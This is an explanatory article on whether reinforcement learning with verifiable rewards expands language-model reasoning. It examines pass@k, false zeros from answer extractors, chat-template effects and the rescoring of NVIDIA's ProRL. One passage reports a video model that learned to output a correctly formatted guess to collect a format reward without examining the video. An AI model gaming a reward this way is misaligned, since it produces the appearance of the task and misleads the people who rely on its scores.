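# Weak and distilled starting models as a confound in claims that reinforcement learning expands reasoning

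## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning expanded a model's reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to train language models using problems that a computer program can grade, such as a sum or a coding exercise with a set of tests. The model writes answers, the program marks them, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method, which has since become a standard way to make a general language model good at solving mathematical problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that a model's average single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over one such training run.

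Researchers disagree about what a model gains when reinforcement learning improves its reasoning. The model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may now reliably solve problems it previously solved only occasionally. Studies that claim new ability usually point to problems that the trained model solves but the starting model (the exact checkpoint, or saved version, from which the run began) never solved in many attempts. How strongly this evidence supports the claim depends on details of the training and scoring that are easy to overlook.

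### The training loop

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual form of the loop. The model samples several answers to a problem, which differ because sampling is random. A verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded answers more probable and unrewarded ones less probable, and the loop repeats with another problem.

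For mathematics, a model's answer is a page or more of text, so the verifier needs an answer extractor to find the final result before comparing it with the correct one. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, Lambert and colleagues used the final number in the text. DeepSeek-AI required the final answer in a specified form, for example inside a box, so that a simple rule could locate it. The reward therefore depends on the extractor as well as on the mathematics, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) acknowledges that imperfect extraction and matching can distort the check.

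Both teams also trained presentation directly. DeepSeek-AI added a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Lambert and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 10 points from any answer that reached the maximum length without finishing. In practice, then, RLVR teaches a model both to solve problems and to format and finish its answers properly, and a higher score afterwards may reflect either.

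The update itself has a property that matters for claims about unsolved problems. DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem (16 in their runs) and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive Aᵢ makes the model more likely to produce answer i, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one answer in 16 is correct, that answer gets a value of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26, so a rare correct answer affects the update much more than any single wrong one. If all 16 fail and correctness is the only reward, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem on that pass.

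### Where a run starts

Reinforcement learning can start from four kinds of checkpoint. A pretrained base model has learned only to predict text. DeepSeek-AI started from one of these to train R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME figures above. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests and suitable responses. Lambert and colleagues started from such models, which they had also tuned on human-style preferences between answers. A distilled model has learned from the written reasoning of a stronger teacher, as DeepSeek-AI's smaller released models did. The fourth kind has already been through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to this case, since it went through two stages of reinforcement learning with a round of supervised training in between.

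The literature blurs these differences by calling nearly any starting model "the base model". *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses the phrase for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model that had learned long-form reasoning from a teacher before the reinforcement learning run began. The claim that RLVR exceeded the base model therefore means something different for that checkpoint than for one that has only been pretrained.

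Lambert and colleagues noticed early that the choice of starting model affects results, and called the model's initial capabilities "a confounding factor". They ran the same training from a weaker and a stronger checkpoint of the same lineage. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the weaker one had to move further from its starting point, and the stronger one usually did better on test problems. So a steep rise from a weak checkpoint can be mostly catching up to what a stronger one could already do.

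### Measuring what a model can do at all

The usual measure of a model's reach is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is accepted, averaged over problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, put it into the form now in general use. Sampling exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy result, so they drew a larger number n (200 in their case), counted the c answers that passed, and computed for each problem

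pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no success.

Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a problem and 2 pass. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. If all 10 answers to a second problem fail, its pass@3 is 0, and the average over the two problems is about 0.27. Chen and colleagues show that plugging the observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts gives a biased estimate. For the first problem, it gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49, which is too low because the formula treats the three picks as if the same failed answer could turn up twice.

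Researchers make k, the number of attempts, large because a single attempt shows only what a model typically does. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their 12-billion-parameter model solves in one attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The third looks out of reach on one attempt, but the model would solve it at least once in 100 independent attempts about 39% of the time, and in 1,000 attempts almost always. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to RLVR for this reason in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that if training adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than its starting model even when both get many tries. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once within a stated number of samples, can keep rising over thousands of samples. On dice puzzles used by Wu and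 colleagues, the distilled starting model solved none within four attempts, 48% within 1,024, and all of them within 8,192.

Large k also has drawbacks. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Passing a full set of code tests by luck is much harder. Coverage also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. A coverage figure therefore applies only to a model with a particular prompt, temperature, length limit and extractor.

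### What a zero shows

When c is 0, the formula returns 0 for every k, whatever the model's true success rate. If each answer passes with probability s, then n independent answers all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for s gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

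| Failures in a row | Upper 95% bound on the success rate | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 1 in 6 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 1 in 342 |
| 8,192 | 0.037% | 1 in 2,735 |

Evaluations often draw 256 samples per problem, but a model that solves a problem about once in 86 attempts still has a 5% chance of failing all 256. Such misses are routine across a benchmark. If the starting model has a 0.5% success rate on each of a hundred problems, about 28 of them will show no success in 256 samples. If training then makes all hundred easy, those 28 will be counted as problems the starting model could not solve.

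Wu and colleagues explain that a language model's output function gives every permissible finite text some positive probability, however tiny, unless the sampling settings cut it off. Requiring the starting model to be strictly incapable of the answer therefore isn't a workable standard, and "never solves" has to mean "does not solve within this many samples". Expansion means that the trained model solves problems that the starting model does not solve within a large, stated number of samples. Sharpening means that the trained model more often produces correct answers that the starting model already produced occasionally.

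Whether a gain counts as expansion then depends partly on how many samples are drawn from each model. Wu and colleagues consider an idealised update that multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor and adds no new ones. The odds of success then grow by a constant multiple. If that multiple is 999, a success rate of 0.1% becomes 50%. Yet 256 samples from the starting model would contain no correct answer about 77% of the time, and anyone comparing the two models on that many samples would then record an expansion.

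### The dispute, and the confound beneath it

Yue and colleagues argue for sharpening, because in their tests starting models overtook the trained ones as k grew. The best-known claim of expansion comes from ProRL, a prolonged run from the small distilled model mentioned above. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that a "non-trivial fraction" of the problems the starting model failed to solve in 256 samples become solvable during training, though other problems become unsolvable as training continues. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it, so both camps are right about different phases. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated.

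Some of the disagreement is over words. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared training on task rewards with training that only sharpens the model's existing distribution, and found limited gains from sharpening. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* finds that power sampling, a way of drawing answers that favours what the untrained model already considers likely, does not consistently recover the gain on AIME. But sharpening does not take correctness into account, so it will favour a common wrong answer over a rare right one, which a task reward will not do. These experiments are good evidence that the reward supplies information the model lacked, but they do not show whether the model already produced the right answers at low frequency before training.

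A more basic problem is that a zero shows only that the verifier accepted no answer, not that the model was unable to reason to a correct one. Let r be the chance that the model reaches the correct result, and a the chance that the verifier accepts its answer when it does. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the measured success rate is s = r × a. The rule of three limits only s. If a were 2% (an invented figure), 256 straight failures would be compatible with a model that reaches the correct result in more than half of its attempts. If a were zero, even a million samples would give no information about r. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reports a measured example, in which an extractor that reads only boxed answers misses most of what the starting models state on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, but a smaller share of what the trained models state.

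Drug safety research has met the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that when a trial reports no adverse events, readers should ask how many patients the investigators studied and for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. Claims about RLVR usually come with a sample count, which is a good answer to the first question, but the thoroughness of detection often gets much less attention.

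A score of zero before training is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can solve easier versions of the same task. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) solves none of the longer mazes in up to 512 attempts before training, and training roughly triples the length of maze it can solve. The model already solves the shortest mazes before training, so its answers there must be readable. An unreadable format is therefore a less likely explanation for its failures on longer mazes, although a fault that appears only in longer answers could still explain them.

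### Why the difference matters for further training

If a run mainly sharpens the starting model, that model's coverage is roughly the upper limit on what training can achieve. Yue and colleagues use the starting model's pass@256 as a proxy for the best single-attempt score that training could reach. False zeros, which are correct answers marked wrong because the extractor can't read them, make this estimate too low. The trained model then appears to exceed the limit when it has only begun to write answers that the extractor can read. A forecast that extends the trend will overshoot, because the gains from formatting end once nearly every answer is in the accepted form.

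Real expansion would justify more optimism, but training needs a way to start it. If a model has a hidden success rate of 1% on a problem, about one in seven groups of 16 answers contains a success that GRPO can amplify. When the rate is exactly zero, any progress must carry over from training on other problems. In the overtraining study, training only on problems with no successes in eight samples raised coverage at 256 samples above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. However, eight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%, so the result shows that training on apparent failures can improve coverage, but not that those problems were out of reach. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* leaves open how far prolonged training can go and which starting models respond to it best.

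## How can a model that can solve a problem score zero on it?

A verifier accepts a sampled answer only if four things go right. The model must answer the question at all, stop before it runs out of tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes), reach the correct result, and write that result in a place and form that the extractor can read. The chance of an accepted answer is the product

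s = P(answers) × P(finishes) × P(correct) × P(accepted form)

where each factor counts only the outputs that got past the earlier steps. Suppose a model attempts the question in 80% of its outputs, finishes 75% of those attempts, gets half of the finished ones right and writes 40% of the right ones acceptably. Its measured success rate is 12%, although half of its finished answers are correct. Claims of expansion concern P(correct), but a near-zero value of any factor produces a near-zero score.

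### How each step fails

A pretrained base model may follow a question with a second exercise or a list of multiple-choice options, because the most likely continuation of a question isn't always its answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each output was an attempt to answer. When the prompt was the bare question, every output from the Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, was an attempt. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, had the lowest share of attempts among the six.

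A model can also reach the answer and fail to stop, or fall into a loop before it gets there. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's outputs on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set, ended in repetition. The figure was about 20% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Such an output may reach the token limit before any answer appears. If the answer does appear, an extractor that takes the last number may take one from the text after it instead.

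Training sometimes makes this worse by lengthening outputs. The standard form of GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers grew longer as a result. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a format rule that required only a single opening tag let outputs lengthen rapidly with no gain in reward, until a stricter rule stopped the trailing text. Distilled models are especially likely to exceed the token limit because they have learned to write long answers.

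A model can score zero because it reasons badly, which is what a benchmark is meant to detect, or because it gives a correct answer in a form the grader doesn't accept. The accepted forms are fairly arbitrary. The prompt in *Guided-RLVR* (2026) requires the final answer inside a pair of answer tags, every fraction and formula in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), and a closing marker, and the reward penalizes any text after the tags. Other evaluation programs look for the last box in the text or for a line that begins "Answer:", whereas *Same Answer, New Box* uses one extractor that reads an explicitly stated answer in any of several places.

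An extractor that accepts several answer formats can make this last kind of failure rare. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) tried four patterns in turn on GSM8K answers, with the fourth taking the last standalone number in the output. Extraction failed on fewer than 0.1% of outputs. On MATH, most extraction failures came from outputs with no final boxed answer, and few came from notation the parser could not handle.

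### Opposite causes, identical curves

Suppose two hypothetical models always answer and always finish, so only reasoning and format affect their scores. The first reasons correctly 20% of the time but writes only 0.1% of its correct results in an acceptable format. The second reasons correctly only 0.1% of the time but writes 20% of its correct results in an acceptable format. For now, we assume that reasoning and formatting succeed or fail independently.

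| | Good reasoning, poor format | Poor reasoning, better format |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the correct result | 20% | 0.1% |
| Writes a correct result acceptably | 0.1% | 20% |
| Accepted answers per sample | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| pass@256 | 5% | 5% |
| pass@8,192 | 81% | 81% |
| Expected correct results in 256 samples, in any form | 51 | 0.26 |
| Single-attempt score after a complete format repair | 20% | 0.1% |

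Since pass@k depends only on the product, both models have the same pass@k at every k, and drawing more samples won't distinguish them. For either model, 256 samples will contain no accepted answer about 95% of the time. When that happens, a researcher will list the problem as one that the starting model never solves.

If training teaches the good reasoner only where to put the answer, its single-attempt score rises a thousandfold and its pass@256 becomes practically 100%, which counts as an expansion by the usual criterion. The same training gives the poor reasoner a pass@256 of only about 23%, and any further rise has to come from better reasoning. Someone who read the 256 original outputs from each model could tell the two apart, because the good reasoner's would contain about fifty correct results and the poor reasoner's probably none.

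### Where independence breaks

The four-factor product is exact because each factor is conditional on the steps before it. Multiplying the factors' benchmark averages can introduce errors, because this assumes that the steps fail independently, and they often don't.

A model can score zero on a problem it can solve because the token budget cuts off its answer. This happens most often on hard problems, which tend to need longer answers and where the reasoning is also least reliable. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base's incorrect answers averaged 1,039 characters and its correct ones 621. For R1-Zero, the averages were 8,206 and 4,965. R1-Zero also gave more unformatted answers than the base model, and these averaged 7,870 characters, nearly as long as its incorrect ones. So training doesn't always improve formatting, and the trained model can also get false zeros.

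The format success rate also depends on the type of answer. A whole number is easy to extract and compare, but a fraction, an interval or an expression with a square root can be written in many equivalent ways. A model's rate may therefore be near 100% on some problems and near zero on others. Asking for a particular format can also change the reasoning that precedes the answer, in which case P(correct) itself depends on the format requested and isn't a fixed number to multiply by the format success rate. The chat template experiments below suggest that this happens.

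### Occasional and systematic format failures

When a model makes format errors in only some of its samples, more sampling overcomes them. If correct answers are rare, a model that formats only one in ten of them acceptably needs about ten times as many samples to reach the coverage it would have with perfect formatting.

A model can score zero on a problem it can solve if a systematic failure, such as an answer format the extractor rejects, occurs in every sample. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, each of which the model solves 20% of the time. Half have whole-number answers, which the extractor always accepts. The rest have fractions, which the model always writes in LaTeX and the extractor always rejects. The average format success rate is 50%, and if the failures were spread evenly across problems, 256 samples would be enough to solve all 100. Instead, coverage stays at 50 problems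 however many samples are drawn. The extractor causes this plateau, which would usually be interpreted as the limit of the model's ability.

A grading program can easily give correct answers a score of zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short sample program for rewarding mathematical answers, but its pattern for boxed answers excludes any that contain curly braces. LaTeX writes one half as `\frac{1}{2}`, so the pattern cannot match a boxed LaTeX fraction. If the text has no line such as "Answer: ..." to fall back on, the program returns nothing and the reward is zero. When it does extract an answer, it compares the two strings character by character, so `0.5` and `1/2` count as different. The program also ignores answer tags, so a model trained to follow the prompt in *Guided-RLVR* would score close to zero even when its answers contain no fractions.

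A systematic fault can make training appear to have expanded reasoning if it affects only the starting model, whereas a fault shared by both models lowers both scores. This imbalance arises naturally when the trained model has practised on the evaluation's own format. ProRL, for example, had trained on Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, and Wu and colleagues had to repair both the prompts and the answer extraction before they could score ProRL's starting model on it.

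The two kinds of failure aren't completely distinct. A model that appears to always write LaTeX may have a one-in-a-billion chance of writing something else, and sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can reduce that chance to exactly zero. The difference between one in a billion and zero doesn't matter in an evaluation with a few thousand samples.

### Chat templates

A chat template is fixed text placed around a question to mark it as a user's request and to introduce the reply. Instruction-tuned models are trained on many examples that use their template, but a base model may not have been trained on any, so the template can improve or disrupt its behaviour.

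Liu and colleagues made the most direct study of this effect. They compared three prompts on six models: Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the general version of Qwen2.5 at 7 billion, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. The R1 template, taken from DeepSeek-R1, describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. The Qwen-Math template uses Qwen's chat markers and an instruction to reason step by step and box the final answer. The third prompt was the question alone. The R1 template made the Llama and DeepSeek models answer more often, but the Qwen2.5 models answered most reliably with no template. With a suitable prompt, every model produced some correct answers within eight samples.

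They then scored the two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks, taking one answer of up to 3,000 tokens per problem and always choosing the most likely next token. They also included a few-shot prompt, which placed four solved examples before the question.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average of five | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
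| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Bare question | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

The 7B model solved 345 of the 500 MATH-500 problems when prompted with only the question and none under the R1 template, with the same parameters in both cases. Anyone who started an RLVR run from that model with the R1 template, and took the initial score of zero as its ability, would have credited training with every problem the model later solved.

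Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the 1.5B model under each of the three prompts. They used Dr. GRPO, their variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. The runs started at very different scores, but with a suitable set of training questions, all of them reached an average of about 40%. With the R1 template, the score rose about 32 points from 7.9%, but the first 25 points only brought the model back to its score on the bare question. Liu and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning reconstructing a capability that the template had destroyed.

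Their best 7B model averaged 51.4% after training with the Qwen-Math template, 25 points above its starting model with that template and 13 points above the starting model given the bare question. Removing the template therefore accounts for about half of the apparent gain, without any training. No prompt they tried produced the other 13 points, but scores based on one answer per question can't establish whether the starting model would have found those solutions with more samples.

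The mismatched R1 template may have disturbed the 1.5B model's reasoning as well as the format of its answers. If the model had only needed to learn where the answer tags go, easy questions should have taught it as well as hard ones. But under this template, runs on narrow question sets levelled off at lower accuracy than a run on a broad mixture of 57,000 questions. Under the better-matched Qwen-Math template, training on 8,000 grade-school arithmetic questions gave the best final result. It nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests, presumably by drawing out methods the model already had.

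Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math saw questions and answers joined together as plain text in pretraining, so that a bare question already looks like the beginning of a familiar document. To create a comparable case, they trained Llama-3.2-3B further on mathematical text and then on joined questions and answers. Before reinforcement learning, this model averaged 0.14%, compared with 3.3% for the original Llama. After reinforcement learning with the R1 template, it reached 20.7%, while the original reached only 6.8%. The extra mathematical training is unlikely to have made the model worse at mathematics, so its near-zero starting score probably reflects a mismatch with the prompt. The original's low score seems to have been a more accurate measure of its ability.

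Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's pretraining data, may also explain the high scores on bare questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the official chat template sharply lowers Qwen base models' scores on MATH-500, and found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brings scores back to their level without the template. But when they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figure fell to zero. Bare questions may therefore work well partly because they prompt the model to recite memorized text.

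Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The same audit found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete word for word only 0.37% of the problems in Minerva Math, a set of university science problems. Yet Liu and colleagues found that dropping the Qwen-Math template raised its score there from 9.9% to 21.3%. Whether a hidden answer came from memory or from reasoning also matters little to the question of whether reinforcement learning expands reasoning, since the starting model could already produce it.

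Instruction-tuned models are less fragile, but their scores also change with the answer format. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, tested four such models with boxed answers and with tagged answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each scored about 7 points lower with tags, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1 point higher. The newer Qwen3-4B also did better with tags, gaining 4 points on MATH-500 and 7 on OlympiadBench. *R3L* attributes the Qwen2.5 losses to heavy exposure to boxed answers during instruction tuning. A format chosen because it suits one starting model may therefore understate another's ability.

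### Few-shot prompts

Solved examples are the traditional way to get answers from a base model, because they give it a pattern to continue. They show that an answer should follow, roughly how long it should be, and where the result goes. They don't change the model's parameters, so a gain from examples shows what the model could already do with a better prompt.

A model's few-shot score depends heavily on which examples are in the prompt. The one-example study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on a single problem, which raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 79.2%. Without training, the model scored 75.4% when the prompt contained the same problem and a solution written by the model itself. With four examples from Qwen's official evaluation code, it scored only 59.2%, and its score on AMC 2023, another school competition, fell from 35.3% to 20.9%. A starting model's few-shot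 score can therefore be too low for the same reasons as its zero-shot score. Even with the best example, the prompted model averaged 37.4% over six benchmarks, compared with 40.2% for the trained model, although the prompted model was two or three points ahead on three of them.

### Why training fixes the format first

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accepted answers have in common and rejected ones lack. Suppose again that a model reasons correctly with probability r and uses the accepted form with probability f, independently. Every accepted answer has both properties. Among the rejected answers, the share in the accepted form is f(1 − r)/(1 − rf), and the share with correct reasoning is r(1 − f)/(1 − rf). Subtracting each from 1 shows how sharply the property separates accepted from rejected answers:

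Separation by format = (1 − f)/(1 − rf)

Separation by reasoning = (1 − r)/(1 − rf)

An accepted answer needs both correct reasoning and the right form, so the step that fails more often better separates accepted answers from rejected ones. Suppose a model reasons correctly 50% of the time (r) and, independently, uses the right form 20% of the time (f). Only 11% of rejected answers then have the right form, while 44% contain correct reasoning. Rewarding correct answers will therefore reinforce the form more than the reasoning, even though nobody designed the reward to do this.

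The required format is also much the same on every problem. An accepted answer to one question trains the model to box its answers to all of them, while the algebra in it may be of little use elsewhere. The model in the table above that reasons well but formats poorly could still take a long time to start learning, because only about one in 300 groups of 16 samples would contain an accepted answer.

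Many teams therefore reward format separately, which has its own risks. *FrameThinker* (2025), a study of a model that answers questions about long videos, dropped its format reward after finding that a large one taught the model to output a correctly formatted guess without examining the video further. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek-R1, reports that accuracy rewards alone can teach the format quickly if the prompt is well designed.

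The order of events is visible in the one-example study, which tracked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 while it trained on a single problem.

| Training step | Outputs with a boxed answer | Accuracy by extractor | Accuracy by a judge that ignores the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

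Nearly all of the increase in boxed answers, and most of the gain in accuracy, came within 60 steps. In a separate run on about 1,200 problems, rewarding any answer the extractor could read, right or wrong, raised accuracy from 36.0% to 65.0%. Rewarding correct answers on the same problems raised it to 73.6%.

The last column shows that, before training, a language model told to accept a correct answer anywhere in the text found no more than the extractor did. The extractor was therefore not missing correct answers because they were unboxed. The one-example study suggests that the model may have scored low because its outputs looped, which can prevent it from reaching a final answer. If so, the early gain would come largely from finishing, one of the four factors. After step 60, accuracy rose another four points although the share of boxed answers had stopped rising, so better boxing cannot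 explain that later gain.

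## What happened when the best-known expansion result was scored again?

In 2025, an NVIDIA team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer than usual in a run known as ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). The team reported that the trained model could solve problems the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The strongest results came from logic puzzles, where the starting model also had a systematic format failure of the kind described above. Two other groups have since rescored the trained model with more careful answer checking and found far less expansion, although neither measured how much of the original gain came from format.

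### A long run on many kinds of task

*Scaling Up RL* (Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's technical report on the first version of the model, describes how it was trained. The training set held about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that tested whether the model followed instructions. Training used a modified version of GRPO, with 16 answers sampled per problem for most of the run, and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. Each update left out problems whose answers all passed or all failed.

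Many reinforcement learning setups include a brake that keeps the model close to where it began. The objective here was

objective = GRPO objective − β × D(trained model, reference model)

where D measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart and β was 0.0001. The reference is normally the starting model. As the run went on, the penalty came to dominate and the updates shrank, so the team periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimizer. Each reset let the model move further from its original checkpoint, which makes ProRL a better test of expansion than a short run would be.

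The run also trained the model to end its answers properly. In the third stage the model began repeating answers without stopping, and in the next two stages the team penalized outputs that did not end properly.

The puzzles came from Reasoning Gym, a library that Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe in *REASONING GYM*. The library has more than 100 tasks, each with a program that generates puzzles of adjustable difficulty and a verifier that checks the answers. The NVIDIA team used 96 of these tasks with the library's default prompts, which include an instruction to put the answer between a pair of answer tags.

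Puzzles showed by far the largest improvement, with the average score rising by 54.8 points, against 14.7 in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. *Scaling Up RL* partly explains why. The starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles, and the team found that it consistently boxed its answers instead of using tags as instructed. They concluded that formatting is "relatively easy to learn". That is a reasonable conclusion about training, but the formatting errors also mean that some of the starting model's low scores understated its ability to solve the puzzles.

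### Gains and losses on ordinary benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its starting model question by question. They sorted the questions into four groups: kept (both models solve it at least once), gained (only the trained model does), lost (only the starting model does) and never solved. They drew 8,192 answers per question on six mathematics benchmarks and 2,048 on seven others, which covered science, programming, factual recall, language and logic. Both models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

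The first version of ProRL gained 36 questions and lost 163. NVIDIA later released ProRL v2 to test still longer training, and reports sustained gains in both pass@1 and pass@k. On Wu and colleagues' benchmarks, ProRL v2 gained 48 questions and lost 175, the same net loss of 127 as the first version.

The same comparison for other pairs of models gives these counts:

| Trained model | Starting model | Samples per question (maths; other) | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
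|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8,192; 2,048 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,192; 2,048 | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,192; 2,048 | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4,096; 1,024 | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
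| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | Phi-4-reasoning | 4,096; 1,024 | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OVR-7B-RL (takes images) | OVR-7B-ColdStart | 8,192; none | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Its preference-tuned version | 256; none | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but the rows aren't equally informative. OLMo-2-1B appears to have gained the most, but its figures rest on only 256 samples per question, few enough that chance alone moves many questions between groups. If training changed nothing and both models solve a question on 0.3% of attempts, each has a 46% chance of failing all 256. The question will then count as gained about a quarter of the time and as lost another quarter. With 8,192 samples, both models would almost certainly solve it at least once.

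A rough check is to compare the imbalance with what chance would produce. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as OLMo's 83 and 104 about one time in seven. It would practically never produce one as uneven as 36 and 163.

Lucky answers are a more serious concern for ProRL. Wu and colleagues warn that with thousands of samples, even rare false acceptances can change which questions count as solved. Lucky answers probably help the starting model more than the trained one, because the starting model's answers are more scattered. Across five mathematics benchmarks, training raised average single-attempt accuracy from 54.5% to 65.4% and lowered the entropy (a measure of spread) of the final answers from 1.30 to 0.66.

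Lucky passes are much rarer on the programming benchmarks, yet ProRL v1 still lost more questions there (37) than it gained (16). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why losses outnumber gains overall. It may well explain some of the losses in mathematics, where the split was much more uneven, with 5 questions gained and 56 lost.

Wu and colleagues also followed a separate run that trained the same starting model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They used 256 samples per question. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, the run had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 training steps. After 300 steps it had gained 5 and lost 61, and coverage had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. This run was much shorter than ProRL and had none of its resets, so it doesn't rule out a later recovery. But the counts for ProRL v1 and v2 show no sign of a net recovery on these benchmarks either.

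### Mathematics problems chosen because the starting model failed them

In *MATH-Beyond*, the second group (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) built a test in which any success by the trained model would count as a gain. They searched 53,682 problems at the level of school competitions for ones that small open models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts each.

They took unusual care to avoid false zeros, which are correct answers scored as wrong. In the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, they identified seven ways a checking program can reject a correct answer. Some programs read only the first boxed number, even when the model later corrects it. Others require the word "Answer:", or the full text of a multiple-choice option when the model has given the letter. The team dropped multiple-choice questions, kept only problems with whole-number answers, and used extraction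 rules designed to avoid these errors. They also discarded any problem if neither of two much stronger models could reproduce its official answer, in case the answer key was wrong.

ProRL's starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 115 of the resulting problems. With the same number of attempts, ProRL v1 solved 9 of them and v2 solved 11. Format failure is unlikely to explain the starting model's zeros here, so these successes are better evidence of expansion than the puzzle scores. But they are few, as they were in Wu and colleagues' larger samples, where v1 solved 5 of the 136 mathematics questions that the starting model had failed 8,192 times.

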